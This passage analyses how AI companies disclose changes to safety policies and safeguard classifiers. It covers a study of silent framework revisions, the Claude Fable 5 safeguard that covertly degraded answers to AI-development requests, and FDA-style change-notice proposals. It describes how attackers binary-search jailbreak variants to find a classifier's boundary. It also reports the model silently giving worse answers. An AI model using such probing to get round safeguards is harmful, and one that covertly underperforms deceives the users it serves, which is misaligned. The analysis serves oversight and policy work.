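For each revision, Zhu listed the commitments in the old version, from firm promises to things the company "may" do, and looked for their counterparts in the new version. Zhu then recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated each commitment, and listed any new ones. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what consequence follows.

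Zhu next asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. The table gives an example of each answer.

| Verdict | Change | Company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced a ban on releasing "high" risk models with permission to deploy them with mitigations | The changelog gives both the old and the new rule |
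| Partially announced | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve | The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments, leaving only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions it |

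The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. It has two forms, depending on how one treats partial announcements. If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, then:

- strict rate = (*P* + *S*) ÷ (*A* + *P* + *S*)
- lenient rate = *S* ÷ (*A* + *P* + *S*)

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and omitted 118. The strict omission rate, which counts partial announcements as omissions, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which doesn't, is 30% (118 of 392).

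These rates exclude the least and most open revisions. xAI published no account of its four revisions, which contained another 88 material changes. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. Zhu also excluded five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

About three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict reading, which counts a change as silent unless the company made clear what had changed, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient reading, which counts only changes the company left out entirely, the figures were 33% and 30%. The gap on the strict reading therefore comes mostly from changes whose subject companies mentioned without making clear what had happened to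 it. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. In one of them, it had replaced a concrete benchmark for faster AI progress, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate, with a comparison to unspecified "historical rates."

The gap between 70% and 52% is suggestive but not conclusive. Zhu's significance test (*p* = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share one account and probably the same writers. The gap went the same way in seven of the eight revisions, but it was only two percentage points in one of those seven. In four of the eight revisions, the company had strengthened four commitments or fewer.

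Language models did much of the coding. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, further runs of that model and other Claude models checked the results, and Zhu settled the disputes. No other person coded the texts independently, and Claude's developer is one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu's final codes on which changes were material, but much less on whether the company had announced them. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

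The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. So the finding that companies fully announce little more than a third of their material changes is more robust than the finding that they omit 30% altogether. But the strict rate does depend on how finely one divides the text, and it dropped to 49% when Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments.

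The 64% shows how companies summarize policy changes when outsiders can check the summary against the text. It doesn't estimate how often companies change classifiers without telling anyone, because Zhu studied policy texts and excluded system cards. Outsiders can't check a summary of a classifier change in this way, which gives a company less reason to be thorough. But a classifier update may be easier to describe fully, because it may involve one main change, while a policy revision can involve dozens.

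### Explaining why and listing what

Zhu distinguishes a justification, which explains why something changed, from an enumeration, which states what changed. The legal duties on framework revisions mostly require justification, and Zhu proposes adding a duty to list each material change and its direction.

A company can justify an update at length without fully announcing most of the changes. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, its account ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why it was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what its rivals did. But Anthropic did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 of its framework had only 358 words, divided into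 six items, yet the share of material changes it did not fully announce was 48%, the lowest of the eight updates.

However, itemizing an account helps only if the items correspond to individual changes. An item such as "adjusting the update cadence" gives only a topic, so readers have to find the change themselves. Microsoft also listed six items, and its strict rate was 86%. Companies with itemized accounts had a strict rate of 61%, against 70% for those that wrote ordinary prose, but with only eight revisions that difference could easily be chance.

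In principle, a redline shows every change. Zhu traced the full redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found that it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries of that revision did not fully announce two of them. But a redline mixes important edits with trivial ones and doesn't show whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker. It also helps only if the company publishes it. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with an altered file that had the same version number and no account of the changes. The new text narrowed the framework's coverage from models that matched or exceeded the most capable existing ones to only those that exceeded them.

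Anthropic's records of its changes to Fable 5 also vary in what they disclose. The June 11 entry in the system card lists the altered sections but doesn't explain the decision. In the August post on the biology safeguard, Anthropic explains its reasons at length and names types of questions the new classifier allows or blocks, but doesn't list the individual exemptions it wrote into the classifier's rules.

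A company may have to describe changes to a classifier by category, because attackers could make their requests resemble a published exemption. Publishing a commitment in a safety policy rarely carries that risk, so the company can list every change to its policy.

Even with a complete list of changes, readers would learn less about a classifier than about a policy. When a company rewrites a commitment, the new wording is the change, so anyone can judge it by reading it. But a retrained classifier may not follow its new rules as intended, so even readers who knew every rule would need test results to know how many harmful requests get through.

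## The case for and against making changes public

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of the model's safeguards was hidden from users. If a classifier detected a request for help developing an advanced language model, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse. Researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. Although the dispute was about hiding a safeguard, many of the same arguments apply to recalibrating one.

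### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The safeguard targeted work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces in full the original system card passage, which lists three ways Anthropic might weaken an answer. It could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it wrote, or retrain a small part of the model. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned people from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic expected some developers to ignore the ban.

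Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the card, where it explained the purpose and methods and stated that users would not see the safeguard at work. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind.

But the passage was in a 319-page document, and Anthropic left the safeguard out of its much shorter launch post. In the post, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn" and then covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a rival model). Anthropic also promised to inform users whenever a request in these areas went to a weaker model. That was true, but readers had good reason to think it applied to all the new safeguards. The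 post still listed only three areas after the model returned in July.

The traffic estimate may also understate the effect on the affected organizations. If they were 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received (0.03% ÷ 0.1%). If they used Fable 5 ten times as much as the average customer, the share would have been about 3%.

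Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one. Many automated jailbreaking methods send a model one prompt after another and use each result to choose the next. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request, from innocent to blatant, and the classifier's score rises steadily along the series. The attacker needs about ten tries to find the most blatant version that gets through, testing the middle of the remaining versions each time and discarding half. If the safeguard is hidden, every try produces a plausible answer, and the attacker has to judge whether it is slightly worse than it should be.

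A company with a visible safeguard has to assume that attackers will find the boundary. It can respond by blocking a wider range of requests, but this also blocks more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard can stay narrow, and Anthropic said it chose a hidden safeguard so that it could launch quickly with very few false positives.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic did not also hide its cyber and biology safeguards if hiding works so well, since misuse seems more dangerous in those areas. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic hid its AI development safeguard because it had not finished a robust visible one, since it said that these take time to build. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, had little sympathy for this. He argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that a company that can't meet its safety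 targets shouldn't release the model.

Some critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026) collected several reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

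Making the safeguard visible resolved much of Lambert's objection. He wrote afterwards that he had lost more trust over the silent manipulation than he would have over restricted access, and that he could now test Fable 5 in his own work and know when it was restricting him. The change did not resolve Howard's objection, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

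Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* adds that the hidden safeguard plausibly went against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave (not the classifier rules of the same name). Under this constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short.

The secrecy also affected people whose requests might never have triggered the safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* recounts asking many friends who do safety research whether their work would trigger it. Almost none could tell, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all.

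Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the reversal, and some soon reported what look like examples. One person was switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper, and another after asking why few researchers had followed up a little-known paper from 2012. These reports don't show how common false positives were, and Anthropic published no rate. When it rewrote the passage in the system card, it removed both of its original estimates without replacing them, and did not mention their removal in the changelog. This left the public with less information about how often the safeguard acted overall, although users could now see each time it acted on their own requests.

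### Four things a company can disclose

A company can disclose that a safeguard exists, that it fired on a particular request, that the company has changed it, and what its exact settings are. People often argue about these as if they were a single choice, but a company can disclose one and withhold another, as Anthropic did with Fable 5:

| | AI development safeguard at launch | AI development safeguard after the reversal | Biology safeguard after the August loosening |
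|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | Disclosed in the system card, not the launch post | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| It fired | Hidden | Shown to the user | Shown to the user |
| It changed | No change yet | Announced, with a changelog entry | Announced in a blog post |
| Its exact settings | Not published | Not published | Not published |

### Arguments for disclosure

Safety tests measure a safeguard as it was on the day of the test, so some published results stop applying when a company changes it. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of how well its safeguards work. Changing a safeguard's threshold can invalidate the safeguard results but not the capability results. It can also change the results of ordinary performance tests run with the safeguards on.

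The Fable 5 system card reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task, so retuning that safeguard could change Fable 5's score even if the model stayed the same. Abraham and Bucknall point out that regulators, researchers and businesses increasingly rely on published evaluations as evidence of how a system behaves.

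A company could reply that the card is dated and that repeating every test after every change would cost too much. But readers can't tell from the date alone whether the company has changed the safeguard since. The company can also announce a change without repeating the tests, by stating which published results came from the old version.

A safeguard's errors also harm users and businesses. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Opus 4.8 took over partway through, but only a separate log recorded the switch, so anyone who read just the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. A business that relies on Fable 5 could miss the same kind of switch, so it needs to know when Anthropic retunes the safeguard. Otherwise, if its results suddenly get worse, it may spend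 days looking for a fault in its own software.

Telling users each time a safeguard fires helps the people whose requests are blocked, but it doesn't reveal whether the company has changed the safeguard or whether the same request will get through next week. These messages are even less useful after a company loosens a safeguard, because nobody is notified when a request is no longer blocked. A biologist who gave up on Fable 5 in June would not have learned from them that it had become more useful in August. People a criminal might harm with the model's help may not be users, so they would not see the messages.

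Commercial pressure is another reason to make changes public. Blocks annoy paying customers, while the harm from a miss usually falls on someone else. Goldman noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing. In September, Anthropic released adjusted safeguards together with lower costs for some users and more privacy for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that it could become standard for model releases to combine greater intelligence with changes that address customers' concerns. This doesn't prove that Anthropic loosened a safeguard to please customers, but it shows that customers' complaints about safeguards have become a commercial matter.

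Companies also have a reason to publicize looser thresholds, because customers like them and the press reports them, as Constantin did in August. But companies can advertise that they block fewer requests without mentioning the harmful ones their safeguards miss. Evidence from safety policies also suggests that companies disclose selectively. Zhu found that they were less likely to fully announce changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment than changes that strengthened one.

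Commercial pressure can also encourage companies to tighten safeguards without announcing it. Fable 5's hidden safeguard restricted potential competitors, and Lambert's launch-day Interconnects post, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, described it as a way for Anthropic to entrench its market position. Forethought warns that a company could aim a hidden intervention at a political party or even one person, and that governments could press it to do so. A duty to announce only loosening would not cover these cases.

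Finally, when a company gives its reasons in public, other people can check them later. Anyone could compare Anthropic's promise at launch to narrow the biology safeguard with the change it made in August.

Companies can avoid this kind of scrutiny by giving reasons so vague that no evidence could contradict them, such as wanting a better balance between safety and usefulness. Outsiders rarely have the data to check a more specific reason, but they can check whether a company applies its reasons consistently. For example, people could ask why Anthropic had hidden its AI development safeguard but not its biology safeguard without seeing any internal figures. The reversal also depended on disclosure, because critics were responding to a passage that Anthropic had published. If Anthropic had left that passage out of the card, users would have had little evidence of the safeguard except an occasional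 disappointing answer.

### Arguments against disclosure

A notice can help attackers find weak points. It can show them which exemptions to imitate and prompt them to retry jailbreaks that used to fail.

Determined attackers can detect a change without a public notice if they can see when a safeguard fires. Someone who sends the same 100 borderline prompts every day will quickly see a large change in which ones get through. A visible safeguard also gives attackers information with every request, while a notice does so only once per change. A company that already shows users when a safeguard fires therefore reveals little more by announcing that it has changed the safeguard, as long as it withholds details such as narrow exemptions.

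Disclosure is riskier while a safeguard is weaker than the company intended. Anthropic's biology classifiers were not running on contractors' traffic, and announcing this before fixing the problem might have encouraged misuse. That is a good reason for delaying a notice until after the repair, but not for keeping the fault secret permanently.

Another worry is that frequent small changes would give readers too many notices to follow. Abraham and Bucknall propose a disclosure trigger that would cover changes to classifiers and several other parts of a system, such as the standing instructions a company gives a model. A company that retrained each of its five classifiers every two weeks would produce 130 entries a year for the classifiers alone. Few people would read them all, and readers might miss an important one.

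Leaving out small changes is also a problem, because they can add up. If ten updates in a row each raised the miss rate by a tenth, a rate of 1% would reach about 2.6%, even though no single update looked important. A complete public log can be useful even if few people read it regularly. Investigators can search it after an incident, and outsiders can monitor it with software if the company publishes it in a suitable format. Only two of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered a changelog in such a format. The worry about too many notices is therefore a better argument against alerting every user to every change than against keeping a public record.

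A duty to explain changes could also delay a company in urgently tightening a threshold, depending mostly on when the explanation is due. The company can write a short warning, like Anthropic's in July about extra false positives, while its engineers finish the change, or publish one soon afterward. The delay would be serious only if the company had to complete a full justification or get outside approval first.

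A stronger objection is that a duty to justify changes publicly would discourage useful loosening. Suppose a company publicly justifies loosening its biology safeguard, and a month later someone uses the model to do harm. Critics will quote the justification back at the company, even if the change had nothing to do with the harm. If the company had kept an overly strict safeguard, it would have continued to block legitimate researchers but would have had no decision to defend. Requiring companies to justify tightening as well would reduce this bias but not remove it, because they still wouldn't have to explain the changes they decided against.

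Voluntary disclosure can also put more open companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic described the hidden safeguard in the system card and was heavily criticized, so a less open company might conclude that Anthropic should have kept quiet. Requiring every company to report such safeguards would remove that disadvantage.

A notice without miss rates could also reassure people without informing them. The 0.03% figure for the hidden safeguard measures only how often it would act, however precise the figure sounds. Out of 10 million requests, the safeguard would affect 3,000. The figure would be the same whether all 3,000 came from rivals building advanced models or from students. It also doesn't measure how many of the rivals' requests the safeguard would miss. The July figure of over 99% for one jailbreak technique, which Poireault reported, is similarly limited.

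Even an incomplete notice lets readers know that older test results may no longer apply, and gives them a reason to ask for the missing figures. It is worse than no notice if readers mistake it for a full account and stop asking. A company can reduce that risk by stating that it has not measured the miss rate or has chosen not to publish it.

### Which arguments apply to which kind of disclosure

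The table gives a rough judgement of how much each argument matters for each kind of disclosure.

| Argument | It exists | It fired | It changed | Exact settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For:** safety evidence goes stale | Little | Little | Strong | Some |
| **For:** users bear the errors | Strong | Strong | Strong | Little |
| **For:** commercial pressure | Strong | Some | Strong | Little |
| **For:** people can check the reasons later | Strong | Little | Strong | Little |
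| **Against:** attackers benefit | Little | Strong | Some | Strong |
| **Against:** too many notices | Little | Little | Strong | Strong |
| **Against:** delays or discourages useful action | Little | Some | Some | Some |
| **Against:** reassures without informing | Some | Little | Strong | Some |

The case for publishing exact settings is the weakest, because a cutoff means little to readers who don't know how the classifier scores requests, and precise details of a safeguard's scope would mostly help attackers.

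By contrast, a company has little reason to hide that a safeguard exists. Attackers would expect an AI company to try to block help with biological weapons, so they gain little from having this confirmed. Such announcements are also rare enough not to overwhelm readers. A brief description could still give readers too much confidence in the safeguard, but that is a reason to improve the description rather than withhold it.

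Anthropic's argument about probing is strongest against telling users that a safeguard has fired, because attackers can use that information on every attempt. It is a much weaker argument for hiding changes. If a company hides when a safeguard fires, outsiders need change notices more, because they can't see new blocks themselves. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* warns that a hidden safeguard could gradually cover more topics while users noticed only that the model seemed to be getting worse. Unless the company announced the change, they couldn't tell a broader safeguard from an ordinary decline in quality.

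## Deciding which changes to disclose and what the notice should say

A company that retrains its classifiers every few weeks has to decide which changes need a public notice and which need only a log entry. The rules that apply to AI companies mostly rely on terms they don't define, such as "material" and "noteworthy". Medical device makers face a similar problem, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guidance on it since 1997.

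### When a change matters enough

Many medical devices need FDA clearance before they go on sale. The maker has to apply again if it plans a change that "could significantly affect" the device's safety or effectiveness. The rule covers what a change could do, so the maker has to decide whether to apply before it knows the actual effect.

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) starts with the purpose of the change. If a device maker intends the change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for instance by reducing a known risk, it probably has to apply again. Otherwise, the maker assesses how the change could affect risks and effectiveness, for better or worse. The maker also checks for unintended consequences, such as an operating system upgrade that disrupts other code in the device.

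Both Fable 5 changes would call for disclosure because of their purpose. Anthropic trained the July classifier to close a known bypass, and it announced that the August update "substantially reduces false positives." It could hardly treat a change it called substantial as too small to report. Checking for unintended consequences would also have covered the July classifier's extra blocks on routine coding.

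AI companies could add their own test of whether anything they have published about the safeguard, such as an error rate or a list of blocked topics, would no longer be true after the change. This test is easy to apply, but it can't be the only one, because a company that publishes little would rarely have to disclose anything under it.

### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace the vague wording in current rules with three triggers, each with its own duty:

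| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move past a set limit, refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Re-evaluate the model fully under the EU's AI Act |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | The company changes a classifier, a system prompt, a routing rule or another part of the system around the model | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed period |

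To check for drift, a tester can send the same prompts at two times and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the overall pattern of these numbers has changed enough, the company has to update its documentation. This could catch unintended changes, including the kind that Shire and Kim found.

Retraining a classifier always sets off the component trigger, so the company can't avoid logging it by arguing that the effect was small. A large loosening could also set off the capability trigger, because refusals would fall, and it could raise benchmark scores. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted the weaker fallback model's answers towards Fable 5's score, and that most of these answers were to science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, published one score that included fallback answers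 and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Both kinds of score could rise after a loosening even if the model itself hadn't changed.

The full re-evaluation that the capability trigger requires is too broad for a classifier change. It would repeat tests of what the model can do without safeguards, which a new classifier doesn't affect. Retesting only the safeguards would provide the missing evidence with less work.

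Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviors matter and how to calibrate the limits. They also warn that a company could game the triggers by keeping its results steady on the test prompts while its system changed elsewhere. Rotating the prompts, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

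The choice of prompts can also hide a change even when nobody is gaming the test. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by seconds0, tested Fable 5 in June 2026 on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 15 on computer security. Vals AI, by contrast, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its cybersecurity questions. A trigger based on the MMLU questions could not have detected any loosening of the cyber classifier, because the safeguards already allowed all the computer security questions.

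### Agreeing the range of changes in advance

A company can agree with a regulator beforehand on the changes it may make, instead of judging each change when it comes up. Congress wrote this option into US medical device law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device, and if the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again.

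FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for an AI device should contain, and the FDA's 2025 version keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often the maker expects to update the device. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
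- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance, release it and inform users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles loosening a safeguard classifier. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must reduce false alarms significantly while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) within a set margin of the original's. If it passes, the maker records the change, updates the labeling and tells users, but doesn't need a new application.

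If a significant change falls outside the plan, the maker usually does have to apply again. In the same example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't cover that ability, so the maker can't advertise it without a new application. In another example, a maker of ventilator software makes a change listed in its plan but has to apply again because it judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Departing from an authorized plan generally puts a device in breach of the law, and the FDA can respond with seizures or injunctions.

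Anthropic could have written a similar plan for Fable 5's biology safeguard in June. The launch post gave the direction of future changes but set no limits on them. A plan could have let Anthropic exempt elementary and clinical questions as long as virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked and the miss rate stayed within one percentage point of the launch version's. In August, it would then have needed to report only that it had followed the plan and what the tests showed.

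Such a plan could have failed in the ventilator example. The August change altered what the classifier covered, so Anthropic would have had to test the new version against both the June definition of a miss and the new one.

The monitor example also rightly puts the burden of proof on the maker, who has to show that sensitivity has not fallen by more than the margin. A company that only looks for a statistically significant rise in misses can pass by running a small test. Suppose a classifier missed 1% of harmful requests at launch and the plan allows up to 2%. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 2%, the company could have no more than 12 misses in 1,000 harmful test requests. With 100 requests, it could not reach that confidence even with no misses, because a classifier with a true miss rate of 2% would catch all 100 about 13% of the time.

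AI safeguards differ from medical devices in ways that weaken this approach. No regulator approves an AI company's plan for its classifiers, so the company could give itself generous margins. Publishing the plan would at least let outsiders object before the company used it. Unlike patients, attackers keep inventing ways to get past a safeguard, so the protocol would have to require new attacks in every round of testing. The company also can't plan specific changes for a bypass it doesn't know about, so the plan is better suited to loosening thresholds gradually than to tightening them in an emergency.

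### Whether loosening and tightening deserve equal treatment

Loosening a safeguard can undermine the company's safety case. Tightening one rarely does, but it denies service to people doing legitimate work. In the June test, a block in Claude Code appeared as an error message, and seconds0 warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared among several AI agents. A tighter classifier could therefore suddenly break a business's software.

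The FDA gives some safety improvements a faster route but does not exempt them from reporting. For devices that need its stricter premarket approval, most changes that affect safety or effectiveness must wait for the agency's decision, according to FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*. A maker that wants to strengthen a warning or add a quality check submits a full explanation with the date of the change, and can go ahead once the FDA confirms that the change qualifies for the faster route.

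This faster route covers changes to labeling and manufacturing but not redesigns, so a retrained classifier would not qualify if it were a medical device. The principle still applies well to AI safeguards, where a company should be able to tighten a threshold first and explain the change soon afterwards.

One FDA exemption looks more helpful to a company that wants to tighten a safeguard without giving notice. According to the National Law Review, a manufacturer that changes software solely to strengthen cybersecurity must document its reasons but need not file a new application. But the first question in the FDA's flowchart, reproduced in Medical Product Outsourcing's *Regulatory Perspectives*, also covers whether the change has any other impact on the software or device. The July classifier did have another impact, since it blocked more harmless coding requests.

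Some changes are hard to classify as tightening or loosening. A retrained classifier can block more requests overall and still miss attacks that the old one caught. If tightening came with lighter disclosure duties, companies would have a reason to describe mixed changes as tightening. A safer rule is to treat a change as loosening if the miss rate rises in any category of harm the company tracks.

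Other changes to the system can also matter. In training slides, the FDA tells device makers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. For example, by the time Anthropic loosened the biology classifier, it had upgraded the fallback model to Opus 5. A dangerous request that the classifier catches may therefore get a better answer than it would have in June. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, so the extra risk may be small, but a company that assessed only the classifier would miss it.

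### Notice before the change or soon after

If a company sends its evidence to an outside reviewer before loosening a safeguard, the reviewer can ask for more tests while the old version is still running and the looser one hasn't yet given answers that the company can't take back. The main drawback is that legitimate users wait longer for the change. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology rules, so another week or two would have been a modest delay. Once a reviewer has seen the evidence, announcing the change publicly in advance is less useful, and publishing on the day of release should be enough.

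Announcing an emergency tightening in advance would be a mistake, because it would prompt attackers to use a working bypass before it closed. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has proposed to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, which leaves no time for a notice period. Anthropic could safely announce the July classifier a day early only because Fable 5 was offline. In most emergencies the model will still be running, so the company should publish the notice once the fix is in place.

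Some tightening is not urgent. A company might widen a safety margin because a model's capabilities have grown or because it wants to simplify its rules. A week or two of warning would then give businesses time to test their software against the new classifier.

The FDA already varies the timing similarly for devices with premarket approval. A device company can change certain manufacturing methods 30 days after notifying the agency, unless the agency finds the notice inadequate. The company can make some other changes first and report them annually, and it records the most minor ones only in its own files. An AI company would need shorter periods, because its classifiers change much more often.

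### Four cases

The table applies these tests to the two Fable 5 changes and to two invented cases. The last row is a recommendation, not a legal requirement.

| Test | July tightening | August loosening | One small cutoff change | Small loosenings that add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company intend a significant effect? | Yes | Yes | No | Not with any single change |
| Component trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, each time |
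| Capability trigger | Probably, if the test prompts include routine coding | Probably, if they include elementary biology | No | Only if the company compares against a fixed baseline |
| Could it fit a plan agreed in advance? | No | Yes, if tested against the June definitions | Yes | Yes, up to a total limit |
| Notice | Public once the fix is in place | To a reviewer before release, public on the day | Log entry | Log entries, then a public notice when the total passes the limit |

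Anthropic announced the July change in time but didn't include a figure for the extra false positives. It could have added one within days, after sampling blocked coding requests. A deadline for this follow-up would let a company act quickly in an emergency without leaving users uninformed indefinitely.

The August change needs the fullest notice because Anthropic made it on purpose, had weeks to prepare, and loosened a safeguard against potentially catastrophic harm.

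Suppose a company makes a small change, raising its cutoff from 0.50 to 0.52 without retraining the classifier. Out of 1,000 harmful test requests, the classifier missed 10 before the change and misses 13 after it. A higher cutoff can't catch any request that the lower one missed, so the change caused the three extra misses, and only the size of its effect is uncertain. If the test requests are a random sample, the change lets through roughly an additional 0.06% to 0.9% of all harmful requests. The company should log the change as a loosening and give this range, even though an ordinary comparison of the two miss rates would find no significant difference.

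If the company had retrained the classifier, the scores would have moved in both directions, and three extra misses could easily be chance, but that wouldn't show the change was harmless. For example, three misses in a test of 100 requests are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 8.5%. Outside testers have the same problem with small samples. seconds0 emphasizes that the classifier blocked high school biology more often than virology (15 out of 15 times versus 11 out of 15), but a gap that large would occur about one time in ten if the true rates were equal.

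A log entry should also record why the company decided against a full notice. If that decision turns out to be wrong, investigators can then see whether the company overlooked evidence or never collected it. The Digital Medicine Society similarly advises device makers to document the reasons for every decision about whether a software change needs a new application.

A rule that compares each version only with the one before would miss small loosenings that add up. Under the FDA's draft guidance, as described in Arnold & Porter's *Time for a Reboot* (2016), a device maker avoids this by comparing each changed device with the version the agency last cleared and considering the cumulative effect of all changes since then. When the maker has to apply again, its application should also describe the smaller changes that didn't require a new application.

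Suppose an AI company must publish a notice when its miss rate rises more than 0.5 percentage points above the last published figure, which is 1%. It then makes three updates that each add 0.2 points. No single update exceeds the limit on its own, but the third brings the rate to 1.6%, so the company must publish a notice.

A fixed baseline also makes the rise easier to detect. If the company tested each version on 3,000 harmful requests, it would expect 30 misses at the start, 36 after the first update and 48 after the third. A difference of 6 misses from the baseline would appear by chance nearly half the time, but a difference of 18 would appear by chance only about one time in 25.

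The figure published in each notice can become the baseline for the next one, but every notice should also repeat the figure from launch. Otherwise the company could keep loosening its safeguards in half-point steps, and each change would look minor. When a new model replaces the old one, its system card should give the last figure for the old model's safeguards, so that the company can't erase the history by releasing a new version.

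### What a change notice should contain

A change notice is a short public record of what a company changed in a safeguard, when and why it made the change, and what effect it measured. The FDA recommends that device makers give users similar information when updating an AI device under a plan. This includes a description of the change, the device's current performance and a version history, but not trade secrets.

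Many fields have parts that suit different readers, so the table separates what the company publishes, what it gives a reviewer in confidence, and what it keeps to itself.

| Field | Public | Confidential to a reviewer | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Date of release and classifier version | Dates of any staged release | Software build |
| Models and products | All those affected, and which groups of users | Any exempt accounts | Configuration details |
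| Direction | Looser, tighter or mixed, by subject | Direction for each type of harm | |
| Kind of change | Cutoff, retraining, scope or response | Old and new cutoffs | Training method |
| Content newly allowed or blocked | Categories, with examples | Full rules, including narrow exemptions | Training examples |
| Reason | The main reason and any published results that no longer apply | Details of any bypass | |
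| False positive rate, before and after | Rates by type of work, with the definition and traffic used | Samples and how people labelled them | Users' identities |
| Miss rate, before and after | Overall rates, or who holds them and why they aren't public | Rates for each attack technique | |
| Approver | Job title | Name | Discussion before the decision |
| Reviewer | Name of the person or organization, or "none" | The reviewer's full findings | |
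| Conditions for reversal | What would lead the company to undo the change, and any expiry date | Exact limits | Technical steps for restoring the old version |

The notice needs to identify the affected users because the same model can run with different safeguards for different people. Anthropic has a program that gives verified life science professionals more permissive biology safeguards on some of its models. Admitting a new group to such a program loosens that group's safeguards even if the classifier stays the same for everyone else.

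Companies can usually publish the overall miss rate, because an attacker who knows that a classifier misses 1% of a varied test set still doesn't know which requests get through. Publishing rates for individual techniques is riskier, since attackers would know which ones to concentrate on. If a company believes that even the overall rate is too sensitive, it should name the outside organization that has seen it, so that readers know the figure exists and that someone outside the company can challenge it.

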